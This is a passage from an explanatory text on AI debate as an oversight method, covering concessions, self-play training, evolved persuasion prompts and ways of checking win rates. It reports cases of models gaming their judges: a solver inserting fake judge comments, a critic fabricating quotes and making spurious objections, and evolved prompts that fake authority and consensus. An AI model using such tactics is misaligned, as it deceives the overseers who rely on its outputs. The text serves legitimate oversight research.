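When the debater with the new prompt debates the old version, which never concedes, it still wins 75% of the time with the correct answer. With the wrong answer, it used to win 25% of the time and now wins 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%. Its side-swapped win rate is (0.75 + 0.15)/2 = 0.45. A developer would therefore adopt the new prompt if judging by judge accuracy but reject it if judging by win rate.

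In general, let a be the judge's accuracy without concessions and k the share of wrong-answer debates that the debater concedes. Then

judge accuracy in self-play = a + k(1 − a)

win rate against the old version = ½ − k(1 − a)/2

The win rate falls by half as much as accuracy rises, so the drop is small when the wrong answer rarely wins. If a is 0.95, a debater that concedes every time it is assigned the wrong answer still has a win rate of 0.475.

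Rare concessions are hard to detect this way. Khan and colleagues found that rewording a small part of their consultant prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. If a debater with a = 0.75 began conceding 3% of its wrong-answer debates, its win rate would drop by less than half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance variation in a match of 291 questions. Khan and colleagues therefore also recommend reading transcripts and judging some debates yourself without knowing the answer.

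A concession helps the judge only because the debater already knows the right answer and reveals it, so the judge could have asked the model directly instead of holding a debate.

Some ways of improving arguments make debaters concede more often. When Khan and colleagues had debaters revise their drafts after criticism, the critic sometimes asked for evidence that wasn't in the story, and the debater defending the wrong answer conceded. The researchers reduced the problem by repeating the assigned answer in the revision prompt, telling the debater not to concede, and letting it ignore criticism that would weaken its case.

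### Why both debaters get the same prompt

Khan and colleagues offer four reasons not to give a special prompt to the debater defending the wrong answer, even though that debater has the harder task. The first is that such a prompt leads to more concessions, as they found when they tested tips on deception.

Different prompts could also produce small differences in style that would let the judge identify the liar without weighing the evidence. Such clues can appear even by accident. In the revised drafts, the debater with the wrong answer was more likely to mention that it had received a critique, so Khan and colleagues rejected any draft that contained the word "critique". If such a clue had stayed in, judges would have looked better at finding the truth than they were.

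Third, on a question without a known answer, nobody would know which debater should get the deceptive prompt. Finally, developers who train copies of one model against each other should give them identical prompts, so that each copy faces the same task whichever answer it receives.

### Training by self-play

Khan and colleagues improved their debaters mostly by changing prompts and selecting drafts, without changing the underlying model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the model itself. They started with Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, and first trained it to imitate debates by humans and GPT-4-Turbo. They then trained it further by having it debate itself on QuALITY questions, in two rounds where both sides gave their speeches simultaneously.

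The researchers trained GPT-4-Turbo on human judges' verdicts and used it as the judge. They didn't use the standard model because its stated probabilities were overconfident and it sided with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained to persuade.

The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. To get these pairs of texts, the researchers picked one debater in each practice debate and had it write two speeches on each turn. The debate branched each time, giving four transcripts after two rounds. For each transcript, the judge gave its confidence in that debater's answer. A second-round speech's score was the judge's confidence for the one transcript that contained it, and a first-round speech's score was the average confidence for the two transcripts that contained it.

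If the two speeches in a pair have scores C₀ and C₁, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

P = σ(7 × (C₀ − C₁))

where σ is the logistic function. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 give a preference of 67%, and so do scores of 0.2 and 0.1. The standard method would instead treat the better speech as the complete winner, however small the difference.

This design balances the sides in training as well as in evaluation. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer to the same question, so an easy answer raises both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Each training iteration also covered both answers to each of 1,252 questions, with three pairs per answer, or 7,512 pairs in total.

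Since a self-play win rate can't show improvement, Arnesen and colleagues held a round robin between versions of the model saved at different points in training. They decided each question by the judge's average confidence over two debates, with the sides swapped in the second. They converted the results to Elo ratings and then to each version's chance of beating an average opponent from the set. Training raised that chance from 31% to 67%, and the final version beat the starting one 82.5% of the time.

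Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions held out of training. The researchers report a p-value below 10⁻⁶, but a 4-point difference couldn't reach that level with one verdict per question for each version of the debater. The test probably pooled many verdicts on the same questions, which would make the evidence weaker than the p-value suggests. Accuracy rose with debater skill even on the third of questions for which the starting model, given the choice, would have defended the wrong answer.

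Consultants trained in the same way went from winning 36% of the time to about 50%, but judges became no more accurate. After training, the final debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's, while the consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotes in its second speech were repeated from its first.

The debaters' rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time when it read debates, and 75% when it read speeches for both answers from consultants that never saw each other's arguments. Training the model to win debates seems to have improved its use of evidence more than its ability to expose an opponent's mistakes, which the 2018 proposal relied on.

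Radhakrishnan's 2023 training had brought no such gain in accuracy. Those debaters argued for only one round, and Arnesen and colleagues note that their own had a second round to respond. The extra round probably doesn't explain the different results, because judges were just as accurate with a model that Arnesen and colleagues trained for single-round debates.

### Evolving prompts for persuasion or for truth

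Arnesen and colleagues compared training for debate with training for consultancy. Reedi and colleagues kept the debate format and varied the target, evolving one population of prompts to win debates and another to help the judge find the correct answer.

The first population had 35 prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. Some were very short, such as "You use data to help your argument" or "You're god." In each generation, the prompts competed in a Swiss tournament. Every match covered all four combinations of correct or incorrect answer and first or second speaker, so neither the assigned answer nor the speaking order could favour one prompt.

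A language model replaced the lower-rated half of each family with new prompts based on the higher-rated half. The inept family, which kept its worst prompts instead, served as a control. After 20 generations, the researchers tested the 15 highest-rated prompts on new questions.

The truth target scored prompts in pairs by judge accuracy. It has the weakness Khan and colleagues warned about, because a pair scores well if whichever debater has the wrong answer argues badly.

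The main result is the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on the new ones. A large positive gap suggests that the prompts suited the training questions in particular. The next table gives the gap in percentage points for three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model:

| Training questions | 7B: persuasion | 7B: truth | 32B: persuasion | 32B: truth | 72B: persuasion | 72B: truth |
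|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The gap was smaller for persuasion in ten of the twelve conditions. Reedi and colleagues conclude that competing to persuade produces reasoning that transfers better to new questions.

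A small gap is weak support for that. Selection for persuasion never used the answer key, so it couldn't overfit to the correct answers. Prompts picked at random would also have an average gap near zero if the two sets of questions were equally hard. Accuracy on new questions matters more, and the researchers say that selecting for persuasion often matched or exceeded selecting for truth on that measure.

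Most of the larger differences also come from tests with very few questions. With three new questions, a single hard one can lower the accuracy of every prompt by up to 33 points. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the prompts, which doesn't account for how hard the chosen questions are. With 100 questions, the largest difference was 3.2 points.

They also found a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions, for the smallest model with ten training questions. But the calculation included the inept family of prompts, which they had deliberately kept bad. Those prompts could produce a strong correlation even if ratings barely predicted which of the good prompts helped the judge most.

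In one run with the smallest model, the rationality family led for most of the experiment, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. Typical deception prompts from late generations told the debater to present itself as the leading authority and claim an overwhelming consensus. Because neither tactic depends on which answer is true, Reedi and colleagues warn against using persuasion as the only target and suggest adding truth as a second target when some answers are known.

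### Learning one judge's tastes

A debater can win more often by arguing better or by learning what a particular judge likes. Learning the judge's preferences does little harm when developers use the win rate only as a measurement. Once they select for a high win rate, every tactic that pleases the judge spreads, including writing at length or using rhetoric that has nothing to do with the evidence. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

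A simple model shows how much of a gain might be specific to one judge. Suppose a judge scores each draft as q + t, where q is a strength any judge would recognise and t is this judge's own taste. Across drafts, q and t vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts scores about 2.5 above the average draft, with half of that coming from q and half from t. A second judge with unrelated tastes would therefore rate the chosen draft only about 1.25 above average.

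More generally, the share of the gain that carries over to the second judge is

V(q) / (V(q) + V(t))

where V is the variance. If developers choose drafts by the average score of four judges with unrelated tastes, V(t) falls to a quarter of its value and the share rises from 50% to 80%. If all four judges like long arguments, however, averaging their scores does nothing to reduce that preference.

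Long training may be worse than this model suggests. A story contains a limited number of good quotes, so q eventually stops improving, but a debater can use a phrase that sways the judge again in every debate.

Two results from the reading debates by Khan and colleagues fit this account. Best-of-N sampling helped most when the same model chose the drafts and judged the debates, and some Claude debaters whose drafts GPT-4-Turbo had chosen ranked lower with other judges.

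Neither finding is conclusive. The alternative scoring model was GPT-4-Base, whose strong position bias may have made it worse at recognising good arguments of any kind. Judge accuracy also rose along with the ratings, so selecting for GPT-4-Turbo's preferences didn't stop it from picking the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo may have preferred clearly presented evidence, which helps the correct side more.

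### Training against a weaker judge

The risk grows when the model in training is more capable than the judge, as it would be if developers used an older model to supervise a newer one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this case with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class by reinforcement learning, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

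In their debates, Alice solves a problem and Bob, a copy of the same model with a different prompt, criticises her solution. The judge gives eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without a critic. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

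Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy had started to fall. She learned to add fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge checked less and less, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and Alice's accuracy held up. On problems outside the training set, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. Sustaining her accuracy matters more than raising its peak, because a developer without known answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

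This result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem. Alice could solve nearly two thirds of the problems before training, so if her accuracy was near that, most of Bob's wins were against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They add that a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

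When the researchers made the judge weaker, Bob fabricated quotes even with the limit in place. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and similarly found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

Training also made Bob concede less often. One version of his prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. Rewarding wins therefore helps when a debater must defend an assigned answer, since a debater who concedes is useless there, but it also discourages honest agreement from a critic who is free to agree.

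Bob always argues against the solution, so he and Alice can't swap sides. Even with a perfect judge, his win rate would only be the share of problems Alice gets wrong. A change in either player's win rate could therefore reflect better mathematics, better criticism or a better way of fooling the judge.

### Checking a rising win rate

A developer can test what a debater has learned by changing the judge or the questions, or by keeping the opponents fixed. Each check detects a different problem:

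| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judges not used in training | Tactics that work only on the training judge | Weaknesses that several judges share |
| Questions not used in training | Arguments or prompts that suit only the training questions | Tactics that work on any question |
| Fixed reference opponents | Apparent progress caused by changes in the opponents | Tactics that fool the judge whoever the opponent is |

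Arnesen and colleagues tried the first check by giving their transcripts to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that much of what the consultants learned worked only on the training judge.

A high correlation doesn't show that the debaters' gains were equally large with both judges. If every version's gain with GPT-4o were exactly half its gain with the training judge, the correlation would still be 1. An evaluator should also compare the size of the gains. It also helps to choose a judge from a different model family. Reedi and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 to debate, to judge and to write the new prompts, so their results can't separate general persuasiveness from skill at persuading Qwen.

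Testing on new questions doesn't reveal every kind of over-optimisation. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without a critic, her reward rose on problems outside the training set too, while her accuracy on them fell. A comment that impersonates the judge works just as well on a new problem. The researchers also found that the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was smaller with a model judge than with an answer checker. A win rate that holds up on new questions may therefore show only that the debater's tactic works across questions.

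Fixed opponents matter because a rating depends on who else is in the tournament. In one of Reedi and colleagues' runs, the prompt "You try to manipulate" survived unchanged from the start to generation 15, yet its rating rose from 485 to 628. The prompt itself hadn't improved, so changes elsewhere can raise a rating by at least that much between generations. One possible cause is the inept family, which got worse over time and gave all the others easier opponents.

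Khan and colleagues avoided this problem in one analysis by measuring every debater against the same opponent, Claude 2.1 with a single draft. But as debaters improve, a fixed opponent becomes too weak to be informative. Raising the win rate against it from 97% to 98% takes a gain of about 72 Elo points, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 60%, but a difference of one percentage point is hard to distinguish from chance. Using several opponents of different strengths would keep the scale useful for longer.

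Earlier and later versions of the model can also serve as opponents. Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice with slightly older and newer versions of Bob, and each version of Bob with slightly older and newer versions of Alice. Alice kept improving for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. Their self-play win rate could have stayed level throughout, because each was adapting to the other. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycles between versions.

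Training can also use a panel of judges, as in the example with four scoring judges. Carro and colleagues call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge, and have tested panels that varied in size, mix of judges and method of combining verdicts. Their debaters were existing models, so the tests don't show whether a model could learn to exploit a whole panel.

Any of these checks can lose its value if a developer acts on the results. If they keep whichever version does best with a new judge, they also select for that judge's preferences, and after enough rounds its verdicts are no more independent than the training judge's. Developers should hold back at least one judge and one set of questions until all their choices are final.
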